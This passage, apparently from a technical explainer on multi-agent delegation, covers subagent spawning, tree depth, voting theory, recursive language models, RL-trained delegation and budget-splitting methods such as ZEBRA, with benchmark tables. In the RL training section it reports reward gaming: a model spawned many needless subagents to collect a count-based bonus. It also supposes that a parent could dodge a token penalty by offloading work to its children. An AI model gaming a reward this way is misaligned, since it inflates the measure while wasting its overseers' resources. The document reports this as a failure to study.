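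The lemma leaves out the task message, the report, and the parent's extra turns to send one and read the other. It also assumes that the whole trajectory is known, but an agent can draw the full graph only after the work is finished. When deciding whether to delegate, it therefore has to predict the bridges.

Yuan and colleagues built SAIGE, a system that decides when to delegate during the run. After each step, it estimates which later steps will need the result. If only one will, and cutting the link between the two steps would split the graph of steps, SAIGE starts a child agent for the work beyond that link while the parent waits. Agents store their results, and others fetch them only when needed. Because the parent waits, any benefit comes from shorter contexts rather than parallel work.

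They compared SAIGE with a single agent and three earlier multi-agent methods, allowing at most four agents in total and one level of delegation. Terminal Bench 2.1 consists of command-line tasks, and NL2Repo asks for a whole software library from a written description. Deep Research Bench II marks research reports against experts' criteria, and AgentIF-OneDay sets everyday tasks with detailed instructions. The scores below are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with millions of input and output tokens in brackets:

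| Benchmark | Single agent | Best earlier method | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 76.7 (475 / 8) | 71.5 (542 / 13) | 75.5 (501 / 10) |
| NL2Repo | 48.7 (1,408 / 10) | 47.4 (1,562 / 15) | 49.2 (1,282 / 11) |
| Deep Research Bench II | 51.5 (2,805 / 7) | 54.4 (3,895 / 23) | 55.2 (2,745 / 20) |
| AgentIF-OneDay | 53.6 (189 / 2) | 65.9 (233 / 4) | 71.8 (185 / 3) |

On the two coding benchmarks, all the earlier methods did worse than the single agent, and SAIGE roughly matched it. Delegation helped on the other two benchmarks. The pattern was the same with GPT-5.6 Luna, though the single agent did slightly better than SAIGE on both coding benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues examined the runs afterwards and found fewer bridges in the coding tasks, where late steps often depended on much earlier ones.

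The researchers reported token use but didn't hold it equal between SAIGE and the single agent. On Deep Research Bench II, SAIGE used slightly fewer input tokens than the single agent but nearly three times as many output tokens, so extra reasoning may account for some of its 3.7-point lead. The AgentIF-OneDay result is stronger evidence for delegation, because SAIGE scored 18 points higher with about the same input and only about a million more output tokens.

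More agents and deeper trees didn't help. Yuan and colleagues varied both on the two benchmarks where delegation had worked:

| Agents allowed | Research, depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Everyday tasks, depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.2 | – | – | 62.5 | – | – |
| 3 | 55.0 | 54.1 | – | 69.3 | 67.9 | – |
| 4 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 52.2 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 5 | 52.9 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.3 | 58.3 | 58.8 |
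| 6 | 53.7 | 48.9 | 49.1 | 64.0 | 60.2 | 56.8 |

Going from four agents to six at depth 1 raised input tokens from 2.7 billion to 6.3 billion on the research tasks and lowered the score. The everyday tasks had an average of 2.82 bridges, which would divide them into just under four pieces, so a peak at four agents fits the theory. Larger tasks with more bridges might support more agents.

On the everyday tasks with DeepSeek, SAIGE's predictions had an F1 score of 0.66, where 1 would mean that it found every real bridge and predicted no false ones. Avoiding false bridges was more closely related to good results than finding all the real ones. A parent that is unsure should keep the work, because cutting where there is no bridge can leave two agents waiting for information that neither has, while missing a bridge only makes the parent reread more than it had to.

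### A test to apply before spawning

These findings suggest four checks that a parent can make from its plan:

1. List the steps it expects and the earlier results that each step needs.
2. Mark the part it might delegate and count what has to cross the boundary. One task message in and one report out is a good sign. Repeated exchanges, or files that both agents edit, are a reason to keep the work.
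3. Estimate how much rereading delegation would save.
4. Ask what the child would add that the parent couldn't get by using the same tokens itself, such as a wider search, a cleaner context or an independent check.

For the third check, let the parent's context hold *L* tokens and the child's opening context *o*. The subtask takes *n* turns and adds *g* tokens, the report has *r* tokens, and the parent has *m* turns left afterwards. Delegating saves roughly

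*n*(*L* − *o*) − *L* + *m*(*g* − *r*)

tokens of reading. The first term is the saving from working in a shorter context. The second is the parent's extra turn to start the child, and the third is the material that the parent never has to carry.

The Stockholm part of the congestion-charge question can be delegated because none of its steps needs anything from London or Singapore. The task message has to state which measure of traffic to use so that the root can compare the cities, and the child returns one report. If the root's context holds 30,000 tokens, the child's starts at 3,790, and the research takes eight turns and adds 20,000 tokens, delegating saves about 375,000 tokens of reading. This assumes a 500-token report and ten remaining turns for the root.

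With caching on Claude Fable 5.2, that reading would have cost only 7.5 cents, and the child's own costs nearly cancel the saving, so money is no reason to delegate here. The fourth check is a reason, because three children can search three separate bodies of evidence at once, and groups have done well on this kind of work. If the root has a token budget or a deadline, it should delegate.

One of the Terminal Bench tasks fails the test for delegation. The agent has to build the game Doom for a MIPS processor so that it runs on a supplied virtual machine, a program that imitates such a processor. The build settings depend on the virtual machine's memory layout, the test depends on the build, and each failed test changes the settings for the next build. If one agent built the game and another tested it, they would have to pass information back and forth on every attempt.

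Yuan and colleagues describe a group of agents that split up the work of configuring, building and testing a game but overlooked the link between the memory layout and the build settings. The building agent kept adjusting settings that weren't the problem, while the testing agent kept rebuilding the game and waiting for a version that worked. A parent that had listed what each step needed would have kept all three steps in one agent. It could still delegate reading the game's source code to list what needs building, because only one later step uses that list. But this makes sense only if the source is long and the parent is unlikely to need the details when a build fails.

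## How many subagents to spawn and how deep to let them go

A parent agent with work to delegate must choose how many children to start and whether they may start children of their own. When each agent starts several children, the number of agents grows exponentially with depth. With a fan-out of 4, the root has 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, so a tree of depth 3 contains 85 agents.

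### What is left for the leaves

If the root has 1,000,000 tokens and every parent keeps 20% of its budget and splits the rest equally among four children, each child receives a fifth of its parent's budget, or 200,000 tokens at the first level, 40,000 at the second and 8,000 at the third. If starting an agent uses 5,000 tokens, each of the 64 leaves has 3,000 left for work, slightly more than the length of an average web page. Starting all 85 agents uses 425,000 tokens.

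In general, let *B* be the root's budget, *b* the fan-out, *d* the depth, *r* the share that each parent keeps and *o* the cost of starting an agent. Each leaf then has this much left for its work:

*B* × ((1 − *r*)/*b*)^*d* − *o*

| Depth | Leaves | Budget per leaf | Left for work per leaf | Left for work in all leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200,000 | 195,000 | 780,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 40,000 | 35,000 | 560,000 |
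| 3 | 64 | 8,000 | 3,000 | 192,000 |
| 4 | 256 | 1,600 | none | none |

The last column shrinks because every extra level adds another layer of reserves and quadruples the number of leaves to start.

A leaf also needs some minimum number of tokens, *w*, to produce anything useful. The deepest tree whose leaves still have that much is

ln(*B*/(*o* + *w*)) / ln(*b*/(1 − *r*))

rounded down. With no minimum, this comes to 3.29, so the leaves become useless at depth 4. If useful work takes at least 20,000 tokens, it comes to 2.29, and the third level is already too deep. A bigger budget buys depth slowly. In this tree, each extra level needs five times the budget to keep the leaves the same size.

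An agent in the middle of the tree can apply the same rule without knowing how deep it is. It should spawn *b* children only if its budget is at least *b*(*o* + *w*)/(1 − *r*), which is 125,000 tokens here. The root and its children have at least that much, but the grandchildren have only 40,000 each and should do the work themselves.

Reserves also run short. In the depth-3 tree, the 16 parents just above the leaves keep 8,000 tokens each and have 3,000 left after start-up. If each of their four children returns a 1,000-token report, they can't read all four. These figures also include the start-up text only once. If the budget is in raw tokens, that text counts against it on every turn, so a leaf with 8,000 tokens couldn't take a second turn.

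A flatter tree with the same number of leaves wastes less. If the root starts all 64 itself, each gets 12,500 tokens and has 7,500 left for work, two and a half times as much as at depth 3. But the root then has to read 64 reports. At 1,000 tokens each, they fit easily into its reserve of 200,000, but at 5,000 each they don't.

The size of the pieces matters too. Suppose a job involves reading 64 documents of 10,000 tokens each. Assigning one child to each document fails because each child has only 7,500 tokens left after starting up. With 16 children reading four documents each, every child receives 50,000 tokens and has 5,000 left for a report after starting up and reading. If four intermediate parents are added between the root and the same 16 readers, each reader receives only 40,000 tokens and runs out halfway through its fourth document.

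### When more votes make a better answer

The arithmetic shows what a tree can do within its budget, but not whether its answer improves as it grows. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* works this out for a simple case in which every leaf answers the same yes-or-no question and every parent passes up the majority vote of its children. The theory uses an agent's bias, which is twice its accuracy minus 1. Guessing has a bias of 0, 55% accuracy has a bias of 0.1, and perfect accuracy has a bias of 1.

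The theory starts with what one agent could do with the budget. It assumes that if the agent is only slightly better than chance, its bias toward the correct answer grows as *x*^β, where *x* is the number of tokens it uses. Doubling the bias then takes 16 times the tokens if β = 0.25, and four times if β = 0.5.

A tree loses some of this bias whenever a vote moves up a level, because the parent may misread the message. If the parent misreads a vote with probability ε, the bias is multiplied by γ = 1 − 2ε. Longer messages raise γ but take more compute to write and read. They also limit the fan-out, since a context window of *W* tokens holds at most *W*/*m* messages of *m* tokens.

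Voting then wins some bias back. Three independent agents who are each right 55% of the time produce a majority that is right 57.5% of the time, so the bias rises from 0.1 to about 0.15. For weak votes, this gain *g* is 1.5 with three children and 1.875 with five, and it grows roughly as the square root of the fan-out. But agents that run on the same model often share mistakes. The theory supposes that with probability ρ all siblings cast the same vote, as if there were only one of them, and that otherwise they vote independently. Each level therefore multiplies a small bias by

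α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × *g*)

If α is above 1, the signal grows from level to level until it reaches a ceiling. If α is 1 or less, the signal fades, and a deep enough tree does no better than guessing. With five children, a misreading rate of 10% and ρ = 0.2, α is 1.36. Raising ρ to 0.8 lowers α to 0.94, so adding levels makes the answer worse.

Even if the signal grows, a tree may not be worth using, because a single agent might do better with the same tokens. A tree with *N* leaves multiplies the bias by about *N*^*s*, where *s* = ln α / ln *b*, while one agent with *N* times the tokens multiplies it by *N*^β. The tree can do better only if *s* > β. In the example with α = 1.36, *s* is 0.19. A two-level tree with 25 leaves multiplies the bias by 1.85, but a single agent with β = 0.25 and 25 times the tokens multiplies it by 2.24. No majority tree can have an *s* above 0.5, so if β is 0.5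 or more, the tree cannot overtake the single agent while the agent's bias keeps growing at that rate.

When *s* does exceed β, the theory also gives the best number of working tokens for each leaf:

*x** = β/(*s* − β) × overhead per leaf

With β = 0.1 and 500-token messages, the overhead is 1,250 tokens per leaf and *x** is about 1,400. This excludes the tokens used to start agents, but the formula treats any fixed overhead the same way. Adding 5,000 tokens for every agent in the tree raises the overhead to 7,500 per leaf and *x** to about 8,200, well above the 3,000 each leaf had in the depth-3 tree. As β approaches *s*, *x** grows without limit, which means fewer and larger leaves.

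According to the theory, adding levels helps only when the messages don't fit in a single parent's context. With unlimited context, one parent that read every message could do at least as well as any tree. A million-token window holds 2,000 messages of 500 tokens, and few runs have that many leaves. When agents average numerical estimates instead of voting, garbled messages limit how accurate the tree's result can be. If the leaves are already more accurate than that limit, each extra level makes the result worse.

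All of this assumes majority votes, and the paper tests it only in simulations. These used a fan-out of 5, a misreading rate of 20% and an initial bias of 0.05, and the signal began to fade near the predicted value of ρ, about 0.24. The simulated votes followed the theory's assumptions, so the test checks the algebra but is little evidence about real agents. The simulated trees had 10 or 30 levels, and 10 levels with a fan-out of 5 already means nearly ten million leaves. Two levels with α = 0.94 lose only 12% of the bias, so the signal would fade only slightly in a tree of realistic depth. The theory also fits repeated attempts at one question better than a division of labour, since the agents researching London, Stockholm and Singapore don't vote on anything.

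### Recursive language models

Experiments with real models give mixed results on recursion depth. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system for inputs too long for a model to read well. The system stores the input as a variable in a Python session and tells the model little more than the input's length. The model writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call a language model on each piece. The code can make these calls in a loop, so one line can start thousands of them.

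At depth 0, the model has the Python session but can't make sub-calls. At depth 1, it can call ordinary language models, and from depth 2 on, a child can have a Python session and sub-calls of its own. With GPT-5 at the root, the sub-calls went to the cheaper GPT-5-mini. Zhang and colleagues tested the system on questions about code repositories, on research questions over 1,000 documents, on OOLONG, where the answer depends on nearly every line of a long list, and on OOLONG-Pairs, where it depends on nearly every pair of entries. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost of a run in brackets:

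| Model and depth | Code | Documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| GPT-5, 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| GPT-5, 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| GPT-5, 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |
| Qwen3-Coder, 0 | 66.0 ($0.18) | 46.0 ($0.82) | 43.5 ($0.32) | 17.3 ($1.77) |
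| Qwen3-Coder, 1 | 56.0 ($0.92) | 44.7 ($0.84) | 48.0 ($0.61) | 23.1 ($1.02) |
| Qwen3-Coder, 2 | 54.0 ($1.88) | 68.0 ($1.05) | 26.0 ($1.03) | 19.0 ($1.61) |
| Qwen3-Coder, 3 | 44.0 ($1.65) | 68.7 ($1.10) | 32.0 ($0.80) | 21.1 ($1.67) |

For GPT-5, the first level of sub-calls brought most of the benefit. Going from depth 1 to depth 3 raised its score on OOLONG-Pairs by 18 points but barely changed the average of the other three tests. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, so that gain is uncertain. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did about as well as the recursive system on the document questions (94) and the code questions (64) when it read the text from a file, but it scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs. Recursion helped much more when the model had to process almost all of the input than when it only had to find the right passage.

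Qwen3-Coder's average score fell by only one to two points from depth 1 to depths 2 and 3, but its score on the document questions rose by more than 20 points and its score on OOLONG fell by 16 to 22. Zhang and colleagues blame the model's frequent syntax errors, which a child with its own Python session can pass on to its parent.

The models also differed widely in fan-out. On one simple task, GPT-5 made about ten sub-calls and Qwen3-Coder made hundreds to thousands. Asked which of two categories was more common in a list of 3,182 questions, Qwen3-Coder wrote a function that made a separate call for every line, even though its prompt contained an extra warning to combine many lines in each call. In another run, it assembled an answer from its sub-calls, rebuilt it several times with new calls, and then returned a wrong answer that didn't come from any of those calls. A model won't necessarily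 choose a sensible fan-out by itself.

The median recursive run cost less than the median run of the plain model, but a few very expensive recursive runs raised the average. For GPT-5 on OOLONG at depth 2, the average cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. A budget based on typical runs would therefore be too small for the most expensive ones.

Wang (2026) repeated part of this work in *Think, But Don't Overthink* with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One test was to find a single fact in a long text, and the other was OOLONG with inputs of up to 65,536 tokens.

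| Test and model | Plain model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact, DeepSeek | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Single fact, Kimi | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Depth 2 lowered the score in three of the four cases. But Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so the drop from 85 to 70 is three questions and the drop from 60 to 55 is one, and chance could easily explain either. DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42.1 is also misleading, because the plain model had found the answers but written them in the wrong format.

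The effect on time is much clearer. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find the single fact without recursion, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Its average token use fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, so a token cap wouldn't have prevented the slowdown. In one depth-2 run, DeepSeek spent over four minutes on a question about "magic numbers" hidden in the text, then answered from memory with the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

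### Training a model to delegate

None of those models had learned to work as part of a tree. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained models to do so by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high reward. A single model plays every agent in the tree, and each agent receives its own reward:

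reward = success on its own task + λ × average success of its direct children

The second term is a delegation bonus. With λ = 0.4, an agent earns 1.0 if it succeeds alone and 1.4 if it succeeds using child agents that all succeed too. The bonus is meant to get a model that rarely delegates to start doing so, but it also rewards unnecessary delegation. Gandhi and colleagues used it in one of their three tests and set λ to 0 in the other two.

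When the bonus depended on the number of successful subagents instead of their average success, the model learned to start many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. The number of subagents and the time per training step rose out of control, and the success rate collapsed after 40 steps.

Training then compares each agent's reward with what the root earned on other attempts at the same task. Leaves make up three quarters of an 85-agent tree and would otherwise dominate training, so the method gives every level equal total weight. In an experiment with crafting puzzles, the full method reached 89% success, compared with 75% without the equal weighting and 79% when every agent received the root's reward instead of its own.

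In these puzzles, the agent has to make an item out of other items, which it may first have to make as well. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on chains of four to six steps, with at most six levels of delegation. In testing, it faced chains of seven to nine steps and could go 12 levels deep. It used up to 10 levels and solved 88% of these hard puzzles, compared with 20% for a model trained to work alone. The other two tests asked questions about long game transcripts and questions that required web research. Steps and times cover only tasks on which both kinds of agent had some success:

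| Test | Score, alone | Score, recursive | Steps, alone | Steps, recursive | Seconds, alone | Seconds, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard crafting | 20% | 88% | 252 | 694 | 180 | 73 |
| Transcripts | 20% | 32% | 7 | 62 | 13 | 175 |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | 5 | 121 | 13 | 233 |

The recursive agents finished the crafting puzzles sooner because most of their subagents could work in parallel. In web research, each subtask usually depended on the one before, and only 1.6% of delegations ran in parallel.

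The reward doesn't depend on tokens, steps or time, so an agent that succeeds after 694 steps gets the same reward as one that succeeds after 252. Only the caps on depth and on steps per agent limit the computation. On web research tasks that both agents solved, the recursive agent took 23 times as many steps as the other, so some of its higher score may come from doing more work. Gandhi and colleagues interpret its deeper trees on hard questions as a sensible use of extra compute. But on the questions that only the recursive agent solved, its average depth was 4, which was the cap, so it may have stopped there because of the cap and not because it decided to.

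De Sabbata and colleagues' reward for single chains of reasoning subtracted a penalty for each token. In a tree of agents, a similar penalty would have to count the tokens used by an agent and all its descendants. If it counted only the agent's own tokens, a parent could reduce its penalty by handing work to its children, however many tokens they used.

### Why trained and untrained models may differ

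One likely reason is reliability. Suppose each agent in a tree has a 95% chance of returning its result in a form its parent can use. The chance that every agent succeeds is then 77% for a parent with four children, but only about 1% for an 85-agent tree. If training raised each agent's reliability to 99.5%, those chances would rise to 98% and 65%. In practice, a parent can retry a failed child, which uses more tokens but makes the decline less steep.

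The untrained models did make such mistakes. Kimi sometimes returned Python print statements instead of an answer. Zhang and colleagues collected Qwen3-Coder's runs as training material and found that 16% of the turns misused the final-answer marker. They corrected these errors and trained a small Qwen model on about 1,000 of the runs. Its scores rose by a median of 28%, and it worked more than three times as fast. The training covered only the root's behaviour, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how a parent manages its children.

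The tasks also differ. Every step in a crafting puzzle is a smaller crafting puzzle, so one skill serves at every level and the puzzle's structure determines the depth. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks split into different kinds of work, such as searching, coding and checking. On the transcripts, where the natural plan is to divide the text once, nearly all of their trained agent's successful runs used a single level of children. This agrees with the results without training on OOLONG, where a second level added almost nothing for GPT-5 and seemed to hurt the weaker models, and with the SAIGE experiments, where extra levels generally lowered scores. Training seems to make deep trees workable on deeply nested tasks, but there is little evidence so far that it makes depth useful on other tasks.

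### What deep recursion can compute

A theoretical result favours unlimited depth. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study a model that can pause, pass a subtask to a fresh copy of itself and continue when the copy returns an answer. They prove that if each context can hold *S* tokens, at least enough for the input, and depth is unlimited, such a model can solve any problem that a computer could solve in time exponential in *S*. With a fixed limit on depth, it can solve only problems that can be solved with memory proportional to *S*. A model that periodically summarises a single long context can solve the same problems, so shallow recursion does not extend the range of problems that can be solved.

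The difference comes from the waiting parents. If a run may go three levels deep, at most four contexts exist at any moment, and together they hold at most four times as much as one. Without a limit, the number of waiting parents can grow exponentially with the size of a context, so the system can store far more than any one agent can read. Computer scientists widely believe that this extra storage makes more problems solvable, but nobody has proved it.

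To decide who wins a board game, for example, an agent can look at one position and ask a child agent about the position after each legal move, needing only "win" or "lose" in return. Yang and colleagues trained small models to search this way on a 4×4 Go board. When the test positions needed longer searches than those in training, the recursive model reproduced 38.5% of the searches exactly, compared with 1.0% for a model that wrote its whole search in one context and 5.6% for one that erased finished reasoning and kept summaries. All three models were the same size and trained on the same searches, so the comparison isolates the effect of recursion better than most.

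The theorem limits how much each agent has to read at once, but not the total they read. The depth it relies on may be exponential in *S*, and copies may solve the same subtask repeatedly. Storing earlier answers would reduce the repetition, but the basic model doesn't do that. Recursion also can't shorten any text that a single call must read in full. In the Go experiments, the largest context stayed small while the total generated text grew rapidly with problem size.

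A game with three legal moves per turn that lasts 20 turns has about 3.5 billion possible endings. Even if an agent could judge each ending in a context of 100 tokens, judging them all would take about 350 billion input tokens, or about 350,000 times the root's budget of 1,000,000.

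## How to divide a fixed budget among subtasks

After a parent agent has chosen which subtasks to start, it must decide how much of its budget each gets. It can give every subtask the same amount, base the amounts on what similar subtasks used in the past, or ask a language model to set the shares. It can also estimate how much each subtask gains from extra budget and divide the budget so that those gains are equal. Each rule needs more information than the one before.

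### Rules that need no curves

An agent can divide a budget equally if it knows only the number of subtasks, so a bad forecast can't distort the split. Equal shares are close to the best split when all the subtasks gain about equally from extra budget. In the congestion-charge run the gains were unequal, and the London subtask finished with 130,000 unused tokens while the Singapore subtask ran short.

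A parent with a log of past runs can divide the budget in proportion to what each kind of subtask used when it ran without a limit. Suppose the root has 450,000 tokens for its three cities, and earlier research took 60,000 tokens for a city with one charging scheme and 180,000 for a city with two. London and Stockholm would get 90,000 each and Singapore 270,000, but only if the root knew beforehand that Singapore had two schemes. The log records what a subtask used, which may differ from what it gained, so a child that kept rereading a file it didn't need would get a larger share next time.

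A model can set the shares without any log, from a prompt that lists the subtasks and the total. To do this well, it has to compare subtasks with one another. *TRIAGE* (2026), a test in which models plan a shared budget before they get any feedback, argues that judging each task accurately isn't enough. Not splitting the budget at all can be worse. *R^3-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions for six programming problems. It used all ten repairing one error after another in a single problem, and solved none of the six. In hindsight, eight actions would have solved four of the other five.

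### Equalising marginal returns

If the last token spent on Singapore improved the final answer more than the last token spent on London, moving a token from London to Singapore would improve the answer without increasing the total budget. A split is optimal only if no such move helps, so every subtask that gets any budget must have the same marginal return.

To derive this formally, let *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) be the quality that subtask *i* adds with budget *x*ᵢ, and let *B* be the total. The parent wants the largest sum of the *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) for which the *x*ᵢ add up to *B*. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the limit with a price λ per unit of budget:

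*L* = Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − λ(Σ *x*ᵢ − *B*)

Setting the derivative with respect to each *x*ᵢ to zero gives

*f*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) = λ

for every funded subtask. A subtask gets nothing if even its first unit returns less than λ. The multiplier λ is the shadow price, the extra quality that one more unit of total budget would buy.

Many subtasks have curves that rise quickly and then level off, and *a*(1 − *e*^(−*bx*)) is a convenient formula for them. Here *a* is the highest quality the subtask can add and *b* is how fast it gets there. The marginal return is *abe*^(−*bx*), and setting it equal to λ gives

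*x* = (1/*b*) × ln(*ab*/λ), or zero if *ab* is less than λ

Only λ is still unknown. A program can find the value at which the shares add up to the budget by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

| Subtask | *a* | *b* | Return on first unit | Share of a budget of 10 | Share of a budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.94 | 0.82 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 3.44 | 1.18 |
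| Third | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 4.61 | 0 |

With a budget of 10, this split yields a total quality of 1.63, compared with 1.57 for equal shares. At equal shares, another unit of budget would add 0.018 in the first subtask and 0.092 in the third, so some of the first subtask's budget would be better spent on the third. At the best split, another unit would add 0.072 in any of the three, which is the shadow price. A fourth subtask wouldn't be worth adding if its first unit added less than that.

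With a budget of 2, the shadow price rises to 0.22. The third subtask's first unit returns only 0.18, so it gets nothing, and the total return is 0.64, compared with 0.58 for equal shares. The third subtask gets its first share when the budget passes about 2.6, but at a budget of 10 it gets the largest share. So no fixed set of percentages is right for every budget. Zhai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they calculated how best to allocate samples across maths questions. Nearly every question got one sample when the average was 1.2 per question, but many of the harder questions got several when the average was three.

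The parent's own work uses the same budget. *The Coupling Tax* applies the rule to a single agent that divides its tokens between reasoning and writing the answer. If accuracy stops improving once the answer reaches some minimum length, the best split gives the answer that many tokens and leaves the rest for reasoning. A parent can budget for synthesis the same way.

### How the goal changes the split

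The derivation assumed that the subtasks' results can be added together. Suppose instead that a parent has six independent attempts to divide between two subtasks. Attempts succeed half the time on the easy subtask and 5% of the time on the hard one, and the parent can recognise a success.

| Easy attempts | Hard attempts | Expected successes | Chance that both succeed | Chance that at least one succeeds |
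|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.984 | 0% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.019 | 4.8% | 97.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.035 | 9.1% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.018 | 12.5% | 89.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.935 | 13.9% | 79.6% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.726 | 11.3% | 61.3% |

If each success has its own value, the parent should give the easy subtask four attempts and the hard one two. If the answer is useless unless both subtasks succeed, it should give the easy one two attempts and the hard one four. If either success is enough, it should give all six attempts to the easy subtask.

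When every subtask must succeed, the parent maximises the product of their chances of success. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the same derivation applies to ln *f*ᵢ, and the parent should equalise the proportional gain, *f*ᵢ′/*f*ᵢ. A third attempt at the easy subtask raises its chance of success from 75% to 87.5%, a proportional gain of about 17%. A fourth attempt at the hard subtask raises its chance from 14.3% to 18.5%, a gain of about 30%, so the parent should spend the next attempt on the hard subtask. Many real tasks fall between the two goals. For example, a congestion-charge report that covers only two of the three cities still has some value, but probably less than two thirds of the full report's value.

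### ZEBRA: asking a model for the curves

The marginal rule is only as good as its curves, and a parent rarely has measured ones. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, had a language model estimate them and left the division to a solver. Their system needs no training. A controller model reads the task and gives three numbers for each phase of the work: the output tokens needed for about half of the phase's potential quality, the tokens needed for about 90%, and a ceiling *a*. Each token figure implies a value of *b*:

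*b* = ln 2 / (tokens for 50%) and *b* = ln 10 / (tokens for 90%)

ZEBRA takes the geometric mean of the two, converts it to dollars at the price of the phase's model, and solves for λ.

On one programming task, the controller estimated that planning would need 300 tokens to reach half its potential and 600 to reach 90%. A curve of this shape always needs 3.3 times as many tokens to reach 90% as to reach 50%, so the fitted curve misses both estimates and reaches those levels at about 230 and 770 tokens. The estimates for the other three phases also differed by about a factor of two, which suggests that the controller predicted a sharper rise than the formula allows.

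ZEBRA has two versions. The first maximises the sum of the phases' curves. The second maximises the product of

1 − *a* × *e*^(−*bx*)

over all phases. With no budget, a phase contributes 1 − *a* to the product, so *a* measures how much the task suffers if the phase is skipped. A phase with *a* = 0.2 still lets 80% of the quality through. The sum version gives a phase nothing if *ab* is below λ, and the product version does so if *ab*/(1 − *a*) is below λ. The product version therefore protects phases that the task can't do without, even if they improve slowly.

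Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested both on 150 programming problems, 50 each of easy, medium and hard. Every run went through four phases: planning, breaking the plan into steps, writing the code, and refining it through rounds of review and revision. The phases ran one after another, but they shared a single budget, as child subtasks do. That budget was either half or 80% of what the task used on average without a limit, and each method ran 15 times per task.

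At half the usual cost, the product version kept 94.4% of the unconstrained quality, the sum version kept 92.0%, and a direct split, in which the controller named the shares itself, kept 88.1%. At 80% of the usual cost, the product version kept 97.5%, the sum version 98.1% and the direct split 94.3%. The methods didn't differ significantly on easy problems. On medium problems at the tighter budget, the product version scored 0.551 and the direct split 0.483. The direct split gave refining about half the money at every difficulty, while ZEBRA gave it 30 to 45% on easy problems and 61 to 66% on the others.

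Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also tested simpler rules at the tight budget:

| Rule | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.488 |
| Model names the shares after reasoning step by step | 0.497 |
| Model sees ZEBRA's curves, then names the shares | 0.498 |
| Model names the shares | 0.504 |
| ZEBRA's average split, applied to every task | 0.505 |
| ZEBRA, sum | 0.526 |
| Shares by past spending | 0.529 |
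| ZEBRA, product | 0.540 |
| No limit | 0.572 |

Seeing the curves did not help the model choose shares, so the solver's calculation was useful. But dividing the budget in proportion to past spending did almost as well as ZEBRA. It tied with ZEBRA's sum version and trailed the product version by a barely significant margin. The proportions, which gave refining 71% of the budget, came from runs of the same 150 tasks with no budget limit, so this rule had information that ZEBRA lacked. A team that runs one workflow every day collects these spending records anyway, so past spending is the sensible default for that team.

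One task, which Hamri and Talgam-Cohen chose because ZEBRA won it clearly, suggests that some of ZEBRA's gain came from giving a subtask enough money to finish. The direct split gave refining about 0.9 cents. In the log they examined, the model ran out of money partway through rewriting the program, and the truncated version scored worse than the original. ZEBRA gave refining 1.3 cents, and the rewrite finished. ZEBRA's smooth curves don't include this kind of minimum budget.

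### When equal shares are enough

On 114 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, ZEBRA had no advantage over equal shares. The workflow had three phases: a direct answer, research on sub-questions, and a synthesis of the two. At half the usual cost, ZEBRA's sum version kept 92.4% of the unconstrained quality and equal shares kept 92.3%. The controller's direct split kept only 82.9%, because it put 67% of the money into the first answer and 11% into synthesis.

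ZEBRA gave the three phases 31%, 39% and 30% of the budget on average, which is close to an equal split. Dividing the budget equally from the start gave about the same result and cost 31% less because it needed no controller. A parent agent that expects its subtasks to be similar can therefore skip the estimation.

### What ZEBRA's advantage costs

On the programming tasks at the tight budget, the controller's call cost about a third as much as the budget itself, but Hamri and Talgam-Cohen don't count it against the budget in their main results. They report that ZEBRA's product version and the direct split spent almost the same in total, about 1.1 cents per task. But their phase-by-phase figures and controller costs add up to 1.33 cents for ZEBRA and 1.08 cents for the direct split, so ZEBRA probably spent over a fifth more.

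When each method's controller call counted toward its budget, the product version still won on programming at 80% of the usual cost, by 0.544 to 0.530. On HotpotQA, ZEBRA's lead was significant at 80% but not at half. The researchers report no such test for programming at half the usual cost, the setting behind the 94.4% figure. But they found that ZEBRA at half the usual cost beat equal shares at 80%, so the better split was worth more than the cost of the controller.

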